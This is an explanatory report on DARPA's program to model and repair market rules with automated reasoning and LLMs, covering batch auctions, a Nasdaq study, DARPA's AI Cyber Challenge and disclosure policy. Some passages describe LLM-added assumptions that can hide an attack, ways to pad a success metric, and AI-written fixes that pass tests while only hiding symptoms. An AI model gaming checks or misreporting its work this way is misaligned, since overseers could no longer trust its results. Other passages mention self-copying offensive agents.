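A proof also covers only the chosen conjecture. A market could rank its orders consistently and treat all its clients alike, and one participant could still halt it for $21. If nobody writes a conjecture about halts, the engine will not look for that attack. IMR's search can therefore find unforeseen sequences of orders, but only for kinds of harm that people or LLMs have already thought of.

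Finally, assumptions can make a proof worthless. If an LLM adds conditions that every seller's minimum is above 1,000 and also below 500, no sell order can satisfy both. The engine can then "prove" that permitted buy orders fill every sell order, because there are no sell orders to check. Analysts can catch this by having the engine find an example that meets all the assumptions. A condition that excludes only the attacker's best move is much harder to notice, because many ordinary examples would still satisfy it.

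## Repairing the rules without breaking the market

The first counterexamples from a new model are often silly, such as an order for one share with a minimum of two, or a share with a negative price. The search stops at each one, so somebody has to rule them out before the engine can find more serious flaws.

People can do this by hand, but it is slow in a large model. In DARPA's Nasdaq study, an LLM added assumptions so that the analysis would not stop at trivial flaws, according to The Vanguard USA. LLMs suit this job because their training text contains many facts that rulebooks leave out, such as that share prices are positive.

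### Assumptions that hide an attack

In the invented market, the engine next found the sell order for 2,000 shares with a minimum of 1,500, which is more than any buyer may ask for. An LLM might dismiss this order too and add the assumption that no seller sets a minimum above 1,000, since such an order could never trade.

That is true of every seller who wants to sell, but not of an attacker who wants to display 2,000 shares at half price without selling any. Adding the assumption would exclude the attacker's order from the model. The engine might then prove the conjecture, and the proof would be correct, but the attack would still work.

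The assumption is safe only if the market enforces it. If the market's computers reject every order with a minimum above 1,000, the LLM has supplied a rule the model was missing. If they accept such orders, the assumption only describes how sensible people trade.

An analyst can look for dangerous assumptions by removing one at a time and repeating the search. If a counterexample reappears, someone can send the order it contains to the market's test system to see whether it is accepted. This takes many searches, and it would miss a weakness that two assumptions each rule out, because one of them would always be in place.

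### The repair loop

Once a counterexample turns out to be a real weakness, the market needs a different rule. IMR would automate this work as well, in a loop:

1. Propose a rule change and add it to the model.
2. Have the engine try to prove the conjecture on the changed model.
3. If the engine finds a new counterexample, use it to improve the change and return to step 2.

The loop ends when the engine finds a proof or time runs out. Computer scientists call this method counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, contrast it with the usual practice of scoring an LLM's programs. With a counterexample, the LLM can see what went wrong, which it cannot learn from a score such as 97 out of 100.

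The researchers had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write programs for ten kinds of planning puzzle, including one about pushing boxes around a warehouse. Each program estimates how far a position is from the goal, and other software always moves to a position with a lower estimate. The researchers required that this software never get stuck before reaching the goal. When it did, they gave Gemini the position, its estimate, and the estimates for every possible next move.

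Gemini needed 3.4 attempts on average, while an earlier method always generated 25 programs and kept the one with the best score. Testing the programs took about 11 minutes per kind of puzzle, compared with 206 hours of processor time for the earlier method. The finished programs worked on nearly all of the 900 new puzzles, most of which were much larger than the practice ones.

However, Pereira and colleagues checked the programs only on practice puzzles, and a program passed a puzzle if no flaw turned up within 30 seconds. IMR's engine is supposed to prove that a repair works in every case the model allows, which is a much harder test.

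The choice of counterexamples also matters. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) tested LLMs on finding a formula that matches some pieces of text and excludes others. Counterexamples substantially improved the results, especially when given in clusters. In the invented market, a single unfillable order might lead an LLM to ban only minimums of exactly 1,500, while several such orders would point to the limit of 1,000.

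LLMs can also help with the search. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) describes training them to produce formal counterexamples to mathematical statements, which made them substantially better at this than existing models. When an engine's own search takes too long, an LLM could suggest a sequence of orders, which can be checked just by running the market model on it.

The loop needs one more safeguard, because the easiest way to remove a weakness is to ban trading. For example, if a market rejects every sell order, it never accepts one that buyers can't fill. DARPA therefore wants repairs that keep the market operating normally, and checking this requires separate conjectures. One might be that the market still accepts every sell order that buyers could have filled under the old rules.

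### Two repairs for the invented market

The first repair turns the doubtful assumption into a rule. The market now rejects a sell order if its minimum is above 1,000 or above the order's own quantity. Honest sellers lose nothing, because the rejected orders could never have traded.

But the engine finds a new counterexample. A seller posts 1,000 shares with a minimum of 600, and a buyer takes 600. The other 400 shares stay on the list with a minimum of 600, so no trade can meet the minimum. The new rule misses this because it checks the minimum only when the seller posts the order, and the number of shares changes later.

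This could easily happen to an honest seller. An attacker could also arrange it by buying the 600 shares through a second account, but somebody else might buy all 1,000 first.

One possible fix is to forbid any trade that would leave fewer shares than the order's minimum. The engine would find a counterexample in an order for 1,500 shares with a minimum of 1,000. Any trade that meets the minimum would leave at most 500 shares, so the order could never trade.

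A better fix is to lower the minimum after a partial sale if fewer shares than that remain. It takes one line of OCaml:

```
let new_minimum left minimum = min left minimum
```

The 400 leftover shares now have a minimum of 400, so a buyer who wants 400 can buy them. Imandra's published model of the UBS pool treats leftover shares the same way.

With both repairs, the engine can prove the conjecture. It starts by proving that a waiting order's minimum is never above 1,000 or above the number of shares left:

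- The list is empty when the market opens, so the statement is true at the start.
- A new sell order has to satisfy the first repair before it joins the list.
- A buy order that takes only some of a seller's shares triggers the second repair, which lowers the minimum if necessary and never raises it.

By induction, the statement holds after any sequence of orders. A buyer who accepts the price of the order at the top of the list can ask for all its remaining shares if there are 1,000 or fewer, or for 1,000 if there are more. Both quantities meet the minimum, so the trade takes place. Enough of these trades will fill the order, and the next one then moves to the top. Buyers can therefore fill every order on the list.

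For example, 2,500 shares with a minimum of 1,000 would sell in lots of 1,000, 1,000, and 500. The last sale is possible only because the second repair lowered the minimum to 500.

An attacker can still display 1,000 shares at half price, but now somebody can buy them at the attacker's expense. The proof does not rule out spoofing, though. The conjecture would still be true if the market also let sellers cancel, and an attacker could then withdraw the order before a buyer arrived. DARPA's Nasdaq team also reached a proof after banning an unusual use of a pegged order.

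### When a proved repair is a bad one

Abolishing minimums would also have made every order fillable. But sellers set them partly because a string of tiny trades can reveal that somebody has a lot to sell, and other traders may then lower their bids. Sellers who care about this would take their orders to another venue, leaving fewer shares for buyers in this one. A model of a single market's rules would not show that loss.

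Even a sensible safety rule can hinder traders. The Taiwan Stock Exchange shortened its cooling-off periods after investors complained that long pauses kept them from adjusting their holdings during a sell-off, according to TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Stock Exchange Eases Trading Rules To Boost Liquidity*. Analysts warned that the change could expose investors to larger price swings.

A repair can also cause trouble in a linked market. If one exchange adds a trading pause, pegged orders elsewhere may keep following its last price, which is soon out of date. The exchange operator Cboe warned of "cascading impacts" in *Market Metrics That Matter* (2025), when US regulators were reviewing a rule that generally stops one venue from trading at a worse price than another displays. Exchanges have a commercial interest in such rules, but the August 2015 pauses, which made funds hard to price, support the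 idea that a safeguard in one market can disrupt another.

### Frequent batch auctions

Most rule changes are too small or too recent for anyone to have measured their side effects. One exception is a 2015 proposal by the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim to replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. In these auctions, an exchange collects orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at one price.

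Budish (2023), in *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*, argues that continuous trading causes a wasteful race to act on news. Suppose a dealer is offering shares at $10.02 when public news raises their value to $10.10. The dealer tries to cancel the offer while nine equally fast rivals try to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the dealer has a one-in-ten chance of being first. Otherwise, a rival makes eight cents a share from news that everybody received at once.

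Dealers cover these losses by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, so all investors pay more. Trading firms spend heavily to win the races. In 2010, one company invested $300 million in a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13.

In a batch auction, the dealer usually has time to cancel. A rival who is a tenth of a millisecond faster benefits only if the news arrives in the last thousandth of a 100-millisecond batch. Even then, rivals have to outbid each other for the dealer's shares, which pushes the price toward $10.10, so the dealer loses little.

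*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) estimated what the races cost. It used nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange, including the failed attempts to buy or cancel that ordinary market data omit. Shares in a large British company had about one race a minute, and races made up 22 percent of trading in such shares. The average race was worth only about £2.

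Aquilina and colleagues calculated that ending the races would reduce the cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17 percent. They estimated that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets, though this figure is extrapolated from one exchange in 2015.

Critics reply that no trade can take place between batch auctions, so prices can't reflect news until the next one. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, concludes that using the auctions as a general replacement for continuous trading would exchange one cost for another. In a simulation based on Aldridge's model, traders as a group were 52 percent better off on an ordinary exchange than with batch auctions.

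That result depends partly on a departure from Budish's design, which fills orders with better prices first. The model in *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) fills orders in a random sequence, which gives traders less reason to offer a good price. How much traders lose by waiting also depends on the interval between auctions. They wait half of it on average, or a twentieth of a second if the exchange holds ten auctions a second.

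### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

The Taiwan Stock Exchange made the opposite change on March 23, 2020, when it replaced auctions held about every five seconds with continuous trading. The exchange expected this to make trading more efficient and give traders better information before they bought or sold, the Taipei Times (2020) reported.

*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) found that trading became more expensive. Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) found the opposite.

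| | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Shares studied | The 100 largest companies | The whole exchange |
| Comparison | Similar shares in South Korea | The Hong Kong exchange |
| Cost of trading | Up 5.1 percent | Down |
| Volatility | Up 5.4 percent | Down 18 percent |
| Trading volume | Up 5.8 percent | Up 15 percent |

Citadel Securities is a market maker, so it has a stake in the answer. Its evidence is also less direct. It had no quoted gap between buying and selling prices for the auction period, so it used two-minute price swings instead. These swings shrank by only about 5.5 percent in Taiwan. The rest of the 18 percent comes from assuming that they would otherwise have grown as much as in Hong Kong.

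Indriawan and colleagues matched each Taiwanese share with a Korean one and left February to April 2020 out of their main comparison, to limit the effect of the pandemic. Dealers lost more to traders who took advantage of their outdated prices, as Budish's theory predicts. This part of the cost of trading rose by 36.4 percent, while the part that covers dealers' other expenses and profits fell by 10.9 percent. In the least-traded third of the shares, the two changes canceled out.

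Smaller companies may even have gained from the switch. Aldridge cites a 2026 study by Lee, Riccò and Wang, who found that shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more accurate. But individual investors in smaller companies lost more money, and faster traders took more of the gains. A single rule for all shares would therefore help some investors and hurt others. Taiwan's auctions also lasted five seconds, so this evidence does not settle the case for auctions lasting a tenth of a second.

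Exchanges have their own reasons to keep continuous trading. More volume brings them more fees, and US stock exchanges earn over $1 billion a year from selling speed advantages, such as faster connections. Budish argues that the first exchange to adopt batch auctions would win customers, but others would copy it, and all of them would lose that $1 billion in income. An exchange that expects this may never adopt batch auctions.

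Some exchanges offer auctions alongside continuous trading. In 2025, Cboe's European auctions handled €3.8 billion of its €12.8 billion in daily European share trading (Cboe, 2026). In the US, its auctions start when two orders match and end at a random moment within 100 milliseconds, according to Cboe's *Market Metrics that Matter* (2026). The random ending makes it harder to time a last-moment order or cancellation.

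### Batch auctions and sabotage

The auctions Budish and his coauthors designed to end a race for profit might do little against an attacker who accepts losses. On the imaginary exchange with the simple circuit breaker, halting trading cost the attacker $21, because 10 of the 11 shares sold at $99. In a batch auction, all 11 would sell at $89, and the halt would still cost only $121.

Auctions that run beside a continuous market have another weakness. Aldridge cites a 2019 review by the European Union's markets regulator, which found that 99.9 percent of orders in Europe's periodic auctions followed a reference price from elsewhere. An attacker who briefly moved that price could affect trades in the auctions too. If the auctions also drew orders away from the continuous market, the price there would be easier to move.

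Longer intervals between auctions could make crashes less severe, because buyers would have time to respond. *On frequent batch auctions for stocks* tested this by matching orders from a continuous market in batches. One-second batches produced nearly the same trades and prices as continuous trading, while one-minute batches made crashes much milder. The test assumed that traders would send the same orders under the new rules, which is doubtful if they have to wait a minute. Auctions every tenth of a second would avoid most of the delay that critics complain about, but they would probably barely soften a crash.

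## The Nasdaq trial and the tests teams must pass

Batch auctions would change how an entire market works. DARPA's own preparations for IMR produced only one repair, a much smaller change for the stock exchange Nasdaq that seems to exist only in a model.

### From SEC filings to a proved repair

DARPA calls the Nasdaq work a seedling, its word for a small study that tests an idea before the agency commits to a full program. The Vanguard USA lists the steps, which come from DARPA's October slides:

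1. Researchers took public filings from the SEC's website and modeled about 10 percent of Nasdaq's order processing by hand, in OCaml.
2. They wrote the conjecture that the order book contains only executable orders, meaning orders that can trade.
3. An automated reasoning engine produced counterexamples, so the conjecture was false.
4. An LLM added assumptions so that the analysis would not stop at trivial flaws.
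5. The researchers changed the model's rules to disallow an unusual use of a pegged order.
6. They proved the conjecture on the repaired model.

There seems to be no public description of the pegged order, but an imaginary exchange shows how such an order could go wrong. This exchange lets a seller peg an order to five cents above the best ordinary offer. It updates pegged prices after every trade and cancels any pegged order that no longer has a reference price.

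| Moment | Ordinary sell orders | Pegged sell order |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 shares at $10.02, 100 at $10.05 | $10.07 |
| After a buyer takes the shares at $10.02 | 100 shares at $10.05 | $10.10 |
| After a buyer takes the shares at $10.05 | None | Canceled |

The pegged sell order is always five cents above the best offer, so no buyer can reach it. An attacker could display a million shares this way with no risk of selling any. Banning sell orders pegged above the best offer would remove the weakness.

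A small change in timing would also remove it. Suppose the exchange updates pegged prices only after it has finished processing an incoming order. A buyer who wants 300 shares at up to $10.10 then gets 100 at $10.02, 100 at $10.05, and the last 100 from the pegged order at $10.07. A detail like this may appear only in an exchange's technical specifications. The Nasdaq researchers worked from regulatory filings, so their counterexample could describe a real weakness or a gap in the filings.

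### What the study left untested

People wrote the model, so the study provides no evidence that an LLM can write one from a rulebook. The LLM's only reported use was to add assumptions, and the final proof may depend on them.

It is also unclear how much time an LLM would save on a single exchange. If modeling one by hand takes up to a month, as Aesthetic Integration estimated, a few specialists could model a dozen in a year. Automation would help more with keeping the models current as rules change and with modeling markets that few specialists know well.

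Ten percent of the order processing may contain far fewer than 10 percent of the possible weaknesses, because many weaknesses come from combinations of rules. If Nasdaq had 100 rules and the researchers modeled ten of them, they would cover 45 of the 4,950 possible pairs, or less than 1 percent. A missing rule could also change the existing results. It might block the counterexample, or it might invalidate the proof by creating another order that nobody can fill.

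The study covered only Nasdaq. Pegged orders on US exchanges commonly follow the best price across all exchanges, so an order sent to one exchange can move orders waiting at another. A model of Nasdaq alone can use that price as an input, but it can't show what an attacker would gain by changing it.

The study also does not establish that the flaw matters in practice. There is no public report that anyone sent the order to a Nasdaq test system, used it in real trading, or measured how other traders would respond. The proof is still useful because it shows that the cycle DARPA has in mind, from a filing to a repair, can be completed for part of a major exchange. But the conjecture was about whether orders can trade, not whether an attacker can cause chaos.

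### Three jobs and three phases

IMR divides the work into three technical areas. Modeling teams will build the market models and assess conjectures about them. Repair teams will refine the conjectures and look for rule changes that fix a weakness without breaking normal operation. Independent evaluators make up the third area, and they may not also do modeling or repair.

Proposals for modeling and repair must be unclassified. Prospective evaluators must wait for an addendum to the solicitation. OrangeSlices AI reported in August that DARPA expected to issue a classified addendum on critical infrastructure, and DARPA scheduled both classified and unclassified sessions for the October briefing (DARPA, 2026). If the evaluators' instructions are in the classified addendum, outsiders may never learn exactly how DARPA grades the teams.

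The program will last 32 months and fall within fiscal years 2027 to 2029. Fiscal year 2029 ends on September 30, 2029, so the teams would have to start by about February 2027, less than two months after proposals are due. Every contractor and subcontractor needs a cybersecurity certification from the Pentagon before receiving an award. DARPA does not seem to have published a budget.

The Vanguard USA reports one numerical target, the share of conjectures that must end in a proof or a counterexample:

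| Phase | Who influences the choice of market | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The team | 70 percent |
| 2 | DARPA | 80 percent |
| 3 | Transition partners, the organizations expected to use the results | 95 percent |

Switching markets may be as hard for teams as reaching the higher percentages. In the first phase, a team can choose a clearly documented market that its members already understand. Later it has to show that its tools work on a market somebody else picked. A team whose software needs months of preparation for each market would struggle then, even if it did very well in the first phase.

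### How a team could score well without finding much

The target counts all settled conjectures equally, so a team can raise its percentage by adding easy ones. Suppose a team has 20 difficult conjectures and its engine settles five of them, or 25 percent. The team then adds 100 easy ones, such as that every waiting order has at least one share left, and the engine proves them all. It has now settled 105 of 120, or 87.5 percent, which is enough for the second phase. With 280 easy conjectures instead of 100, it would reach 95 percent, still having settled only five of the difficult ones.

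An inaccurate model could also help a team meet the target. If the team leaves out minimum trade sizes, its engine has fewer cases to examine and may quickly prove that buyers can fill every order. If the model allows negative share prices, the engine may quickly find a counterexample that could never happen. Both results would count toward the target unless somebody checked them against the market.

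DARPA still has good reasons to measure this. Engines often run out of time on large models, and a tool that seldom reaches an answer would be of little use to an exchange. Because a proof and a counterexample count equally, teams also have no incentive to declare a market safe or to exaggerate its flaws. But the target isn't enough to evaluate the tools by itself. In Capital's account of his November interview, Wilding said the aim was to understand weaknesses and find ways to make markets more resilient, as well as to test them. No target for the accuracy of the models, the seriousness of the weaknesses, or the quality of the repairs has become public.

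The independent evaluators could close most of these gaps. They could write their own conjectures and keep them secret until the test, which would make padding pointless. They could also replay real orders through each model and compare the trades, or plant flaws in a set of market rules and count how many each team finds. For a counterexample about an existing market, the best check would be to run the orders on that market's test system.

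Repairs need a similar outside check. OrangeSlices AI wrote that IMR would recommend "validated" design changes, but DARPA's program page refers to analyzing repairs "on the market models". If a model has a rule backward, a repair can pass every test on that model and still fail in the real market.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that ended in August 2025, faced many of these problems. Teams built systems that used LLMs and other tools to find and fix flaws in widely used open-source software. The organizers planted most of the flaws so they would know the right answers. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyzed the competition in *SoK*, using its database and the finalists' code. Several of the researchers worked at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team.

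Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final. Their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, and each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on LLMs. The spending figures come from DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the later count of real flaws comes from Zhang and colleagues, and the other results come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

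| Result | Final |
|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 54 of 63 (86 percent) |
| Planted flaws fixed | 43 of 63 (68 percent) |
| Real flaws found | 18 in DARPA's count, 25 in the later one |
| Real flaws fixed | 11 in DARPA's count, 12 in the later one |
| Software analyzed | 54 million lines |
| Average time to submit a fix | 45 minutes |
| Average cost per task | About $152 |
| Total spending on computing and LLMs | $359,000, including $82,000 for LLMs |

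DARPA announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63. A year earlier, in the semifinal, the teams had found 37 percent of the planted flaws and fixed 25 percent. Team Atlanta won the $4 million first prize, ahead of Trail of Bits ($3 million) and Theori ($1.5 million).

The real flaws are a better guide to IMR than the planted ones, since nobody will have planted the weaknesses in an actual market. Every finalist found at least one real flaw. But by the later count, the teams fixed 48 percent of the real flaws they found, compared with 80 percent of the planted ones.

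### How the competition discouraged bad answers

A team could earn points for finding a flaw by submitting an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. The organizers could run the input to check the claim, so a description alone was not enough. A finding earned up to two points and a fix up to six. A team could also earn up to seven points for correctly grouping its results for the same flaw, or lose up to seven for grouping them wrongly.

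Teams also lost points for inaccurate submissions, though the penalty was mild. If half of a team's submissions on a task were wrong, its score for that task fell by 6 percent. Even so, Zhang and colleagues calculate that without the penalty, Theori would have finished second, ahead of Trail of Bits. Fewer than a third of Theori's fixes were correct, mostly because it submitted bursts of bad ones on a few tasks.

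IMR could use a penalty like this for impossible counterexamples. It would also need to recognize duplicates. After a crash disabled one finalist's system, its only output was more than 1,200 inputs that all exposed the same flaw. A market engine could similarly find thousands of versions of one bad order.

Fixes were harder to judge. The organizers tested them automatically and, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), also checked them by hand after the competition. The manual check mattered because wrong fixes can pass automatic tests. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and to a simpler program from the winning team's system. Claude Code's fixes for 53 flaws passed every automatic test, but experts judged 20 of those fixes wrong. The simpler program's fixes passed for 57 flaws, and experts judged 26 of them wrong.

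Some of the bad fixes hid the symptom without correcting the cause. For example, when a program got stuck in an endless loop, the tool might make it stop after a fixed number of steps. Others blocked the attack but changed what the software did for ordinary users. Even in the most accurate of the large entries, 16 to 21 percent of the fixes were wrong.

A proof would catch some of these errors, but it would miss a repair that harms traders in a way no conjecture covers. IMR's evaluators will probably need market specialists to read the repairs. That seems practical, since checking each tool's fixes took about one person-week.

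The scores also reflected reliability as well as the ability to find flaws. Zhang and colleagues found that a standard technique called fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs, could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws by itself. They concluded that a system that applied standard techniques reliably could have finished in the top three. Several finalists did not get that far because their systems broke down. Trail of Bits and Theori both stopped scoring partway through, probably because one large project needed about a terabyte of disk space. If an IMR team misses its target, the evaluators will need detailed records to tell whether its method was weak or its system broke down.

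### Why markets may be harder

The competition is encouraging for IMR because the competing systems combined LLMs with software that could check their suggestions, and these systems improved quickly. The finalists' systems each found up to 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Triggering many of these flaws required an input that had a complicated format or met several conditions at once, and LLMs could work out the requirements by reading the code. A harmful sequence of orders may have to meet many conditions too. LLMs have also improved a great deal since August 2025.

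However, the competitors had the actual software, so an input that crashed a program revealed a flaw in the program itself. An IMR counterexample is found in a model, so somebody still has to show that the real market behaves the same way.

A program crash is also easy to recognize. Programmers have tools that detect common faults, such as writing outside the memory a program has reserved, and these are nearly always mistakes. Markets have no equivalent tools. A 5 percent fall in a share price may be the result of an attack or a sensible response to bad news, so IMR's teams have to define harm before they can search for it.

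The competition also relied on years of preparation by others. Its projects came from OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously tests open-source software, and most already had small programs that fed them test inputs. The organizers excluded five projects from scoring because those projects lacked such programs. Many projects also had their own tests, which helped show whether a fix had broken something. IMR's teams will have to build much of the equivalent for each market, and they may need an exchange's cooperation.

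The competitors never had to prove that a program was safe. They could find 54 flaws, miss nine and still call the result a success, even though an attacker needs only one of the nine. IMR's proofs are meant to provide stronger assurance, but the competition did not test whether LLMs can help produce such proofs at that scale.

In about two-thirds of the scored tasks, the systems had to find flaws in a recent change to the software, so they knew where to look. These tasks contained fewer than half of the planted flaws but 15 of the 22 that the finalists found and fuzzing could not. Exchanges also change their rules piece by piece, so an LLM may be considerably better at finding problems that a new order type would cause than at searching an entire rulebook for an old weakness.

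## Who would receive the findings and who could change the rules

DARPA can pay researchers to design a repair, but only the operator or regulator of an exchange or electricity auction can change its rules. The program's public page, DARPA's *Intrinsic Market Resilience (IMR)* (2026), does not mention a regulator, and DARPA does not seem to have named the transition partners it expects to use the results.

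### How markets change their rules

| Market | Who makes the change | Usual time limit | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock exchange | The exchange, through a filing with the SEC | 45 to 90 days, or up to 240 if the SEC holds proceedings; some changes take effect at once | Anyone |
| Futures exchange | The exchange, through a filing with the CFTC | 10 business days, plus 90 days for a novel or complex rule | Anyone, but the CFTC has to invite comments only during the longer review |
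| Electricity auction | The grid operator, through a filing with FERC | 60 days, plus up to five months if FERC suspends the change | Anyone |
| Cloud computing | The cloud company | Set by contract | Customers, by negotiating or leaving |

The SEC's deadline for acting on a stock exchange's proposed rule change runs from the day it publishes the proposal. Under the U.S. Code, the SEC must approve the change, reject it, or open proceedings by that deadline. If it does none of these in time, the change counts as approved. WorkTraining's *SEC deems approved rule changes from multiple exchanges* describes several proposals that passed this way in November 2025.

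Other changes take effect when the exchange files them, according to the SEC's *Supporting Statement* (2025), although the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. Changes in one category must wait 30 days unless the SEC shortens the delay. A ban on a pegged order, like the repair in DARPA's Nasdaq study, might qualify for this faster treatment if few traders use the order.

The U.S. Code (2010) lets any interested person send the SEC arguments about a proposal, and competitors often do. In December 2019, the exchange IEX proposed a type of order that moves to a safer price when IEX's software predicts that the market is about to change. Citadel Securities objected, but the SEC approved the proposal eight months later. Citadel Securities challenged the decision in court and lost in July 2022.

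If an exchange ignored a serious weakness, the SEC could rewrite the exchange's rule after asking for public comment. In an emergency, it can immediately impose temporary restrictions lasting up to 30 days. It did this in September 2008, when it banned short sales (bets that a price will fall) of financial companies' shares.

A futures exchange usually just certifies that its new rule complies with the law. In an emergency, it can change a rule first and notify the CFTC within 24 hours.

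Electricity rules often take longer to change than the table suggests, because grid operators usually debate a change with their members for months before they file it. Some of those members own power plants and may profit from the weakness. Anyone can complain to FERC about an existing rule, but they have to prove that the rule is unreasonable. FERC does not regulate the wholesale market on Texas's main grid, so changes there go to a state commission.

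FERC can waive the 60-day wait. In 2011, it let California's grid operator quickly change payment rules that the bank JPMorgan was exploiting. The bank's traders then found other ways to collect inflated payments. FERC's investigators counted 12 bidding strategies in California and the Midwest, and JPMorgan paid $410 million in 2013 to settle the case. Fixing one weakness quickly does little good if traders can find the next just as easily, which is an argument for searching a whole set of rules at once.

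Bonds are on DARPA's list too, but no single regulator approves the rules for trading US government debt. *The Failed Regulation of US Treasury Markets* (Yadav, 2021) calls public oversight of this market "fragmented". Much of the trading takes place on private platforms, which can change most of their rules without asking the SEC.

Cloud companies have even more freedom to change their rules. Amazon did not need a regulator's permission to stop auctioning its spare computers in 2017. It could fix a weakness just as quickly, but nobody could easily force it to.

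### Announcing a repair can reveal the weakness

An exchange must post a proposed rule on its website within two business days of filing it (Federal Register, 2011). If an exchange proposed banning a pegged order that lets sellers display shares nobody can buy, attackers could read about the order almost at once, but the ban might not take effect for months.

In one such filing, Nasdaq proposed a trading halt around reverse stock splits, in which a company combines several shares into one. According to a notice republished in 2026 by the website Bureauify, Nasdaq processes these splits overnight, so traders might enter incorrect orders when trading resumed at 4:00 a.m., with "a material effect on the market". Nasdaq was worried about honest mistakes, but a saboteur could also have learned from its explanation when to cause confusion.

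In a 2024 filing, NYSE Arca, a sister exchange of the New York Stock Exchange, described a pegged order that avoids trading when a model predicts instability. The model detects up to 90 percent of unstable moments in heavily traded shares, so readers of the filing could work out that it misses at least 10 percent.

An exchange can reduce the danger by asking the SEC to let a fix take effect the day it is filed. It can also ask the SEC to keep supporting documents confidential, though traders must still be able to read the rules they have to follow.

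Electricity markets already have a procedure for reporting flaws that someone could exploit. FERC requires each grid operator to have a market monitor, who looks for flaws in the rules and recommends changes. If the monitor believes that publishing a flaw could lead someone to exploit it, the monitor is supposed to tell only the grid operator and FERC's staff. IMR's teams could report their findings in much the same way.

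But a private list of unrepaired weaknesses would be valuable to thieves as well as saboteurs. Hackers broke into the SEC's filing system in 2016 and may have traded on what they found, according to the futures industry association FIA (2017). The SEC discovered the break-in that year but did not realize until August 2017 that it might have led to illegal profits. People who worked on IMR could also be tempted to trade on a weakness before it was repaired.

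### What software companies and the government do about flaws

Security researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the maker privately and set a deadline for fixing it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, gives companies 90 days. If a company meets the deadline, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the fix.

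A 90-day deadline could be too short for a stock exchange, because the SEC can take up to 240 days to review a disputed rule. An exchange that needs SEC approval also has to announce its repair before the repair can take effect, whereas a software maker can prepare its fix in secret and announce the flaw on the day the fix is ready.

Even software makers are struggling now that AI finds flaws so quickly. Security workers called October 2026 "Black October", according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026). In November, an internal communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA) failed while the agency was fixing a flaw that researchers had found with heavy use of AI. Senator Mark Warner warned that fixing many flaws at once strains systems that "weren't built to handle that pace of change".

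Something similar could happen to market regulators if IMR succeeds. A tool that found 50 weaknesses in a week would leave exchanges and the SEC with 50 rule changes to review, each with possible side effects. They would also have to work out which weaknesses were dangerous.

The US government sometimes keeps a software flaw secret so that its intelligence agencies or police can use it. It makes these decisions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, under a charter published in 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw not publicly known reports it to a board drawn from about ten departments and agencies. The board weighs the flaw's value for spying and law enforcement against the danger to people who use the software. The government disclosed 39 flaws under this process in 2023, but it doesn't publish the number it keeps secret.

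The Pentagon, the CIA, the Treasury, and the Energy Department have seats on the board. The SEC, the CFTC, and FERC do not, but other agencies may take part when a flaw concerns them.

It is unclear whether the board would consider a weakness found by IMR. The charter covers flaws in information systems, while IMR looks for flaws in rules that the computers may be applying correctly. The charter also requires agencies to report flaws found in open, unclassified, government-funded research, but exempts the board from having to decide what to do with them. Much of IMR's work may fall under this exemption.

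### Using the tools to attack

An exchange could use a counterexample to test a repair, but an attacker could simply send the orders it contains.

Wilding conceded this risk in November. His answer, Capital reports, was that IMR aims to identify weaknesses and improve protection. That answer covers DARPA's intent, but not who would keep the tools after the program ends or who would decide where to use them.

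The method would also work on foreign markets. Exchanges in other countries publish their rules, and Imandra has already helped analyze those of the SIX Swiss Exchange. A tool that could model Nasdaq from its filings could probably model an exchange in Shanghai or Moscow if it had a good translation of the rules.

The usual argument for disclosing software flaws is also weaker for market rules. Americans and their adversaries often use the same software, so keeping a flaw secret leaves Americans exposed too. But a weakness in a foreign exchange's rules may not exist in any American market. An intelligence agency could keep it secret without putting US markets at risk, unless exploiting it caused a crisis that spread. The government has almost no reason to keep a weakness in Nasdaq's own rules secret once it is fixed.

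No public document seems to state that DARPA intends the tools for use against foreign markets. Part of the program is classified, including a session of the October briefing and the addendum on critical infrastructure that OrangeSlices AI reported.

An obvious defensive reason for secrecy is that publishing a list of ways to cause blackouts would be dangerous. DARPA requires proposals for modeling and repair to be unclassified, but this doesn't commit it to publishing the results. The Pentagon can restrict unclassified information, and every IMR contractor needs a cybersecurity certification meant to protect such information.

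The Pentagon has been more explicit about offensive aims in another AI program, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE. The Army is seeking agents that would enter an enemy's network, copy themselves to nearby devices, disable their targets, and then erase themselves. A question-and-answer document for contractors describes the program as mainly offensive, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). IMR's known documents contain nothing like this, but that is only weak evidence of a defensive purpose, because an offensive one would more likely appear in a classified document.

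DARPA works on both attack and defense. Its current call for research in information technology covers "offensive and defensive cyber security", according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers ask industry for enabling technologies in artificial intelligence*. In MilitarySpot's *DARPA aims to develop AI autonomy applications*, agency official Turek says DARPA wants to prevent adversaries from surprising the United States and to create surprises of its own.

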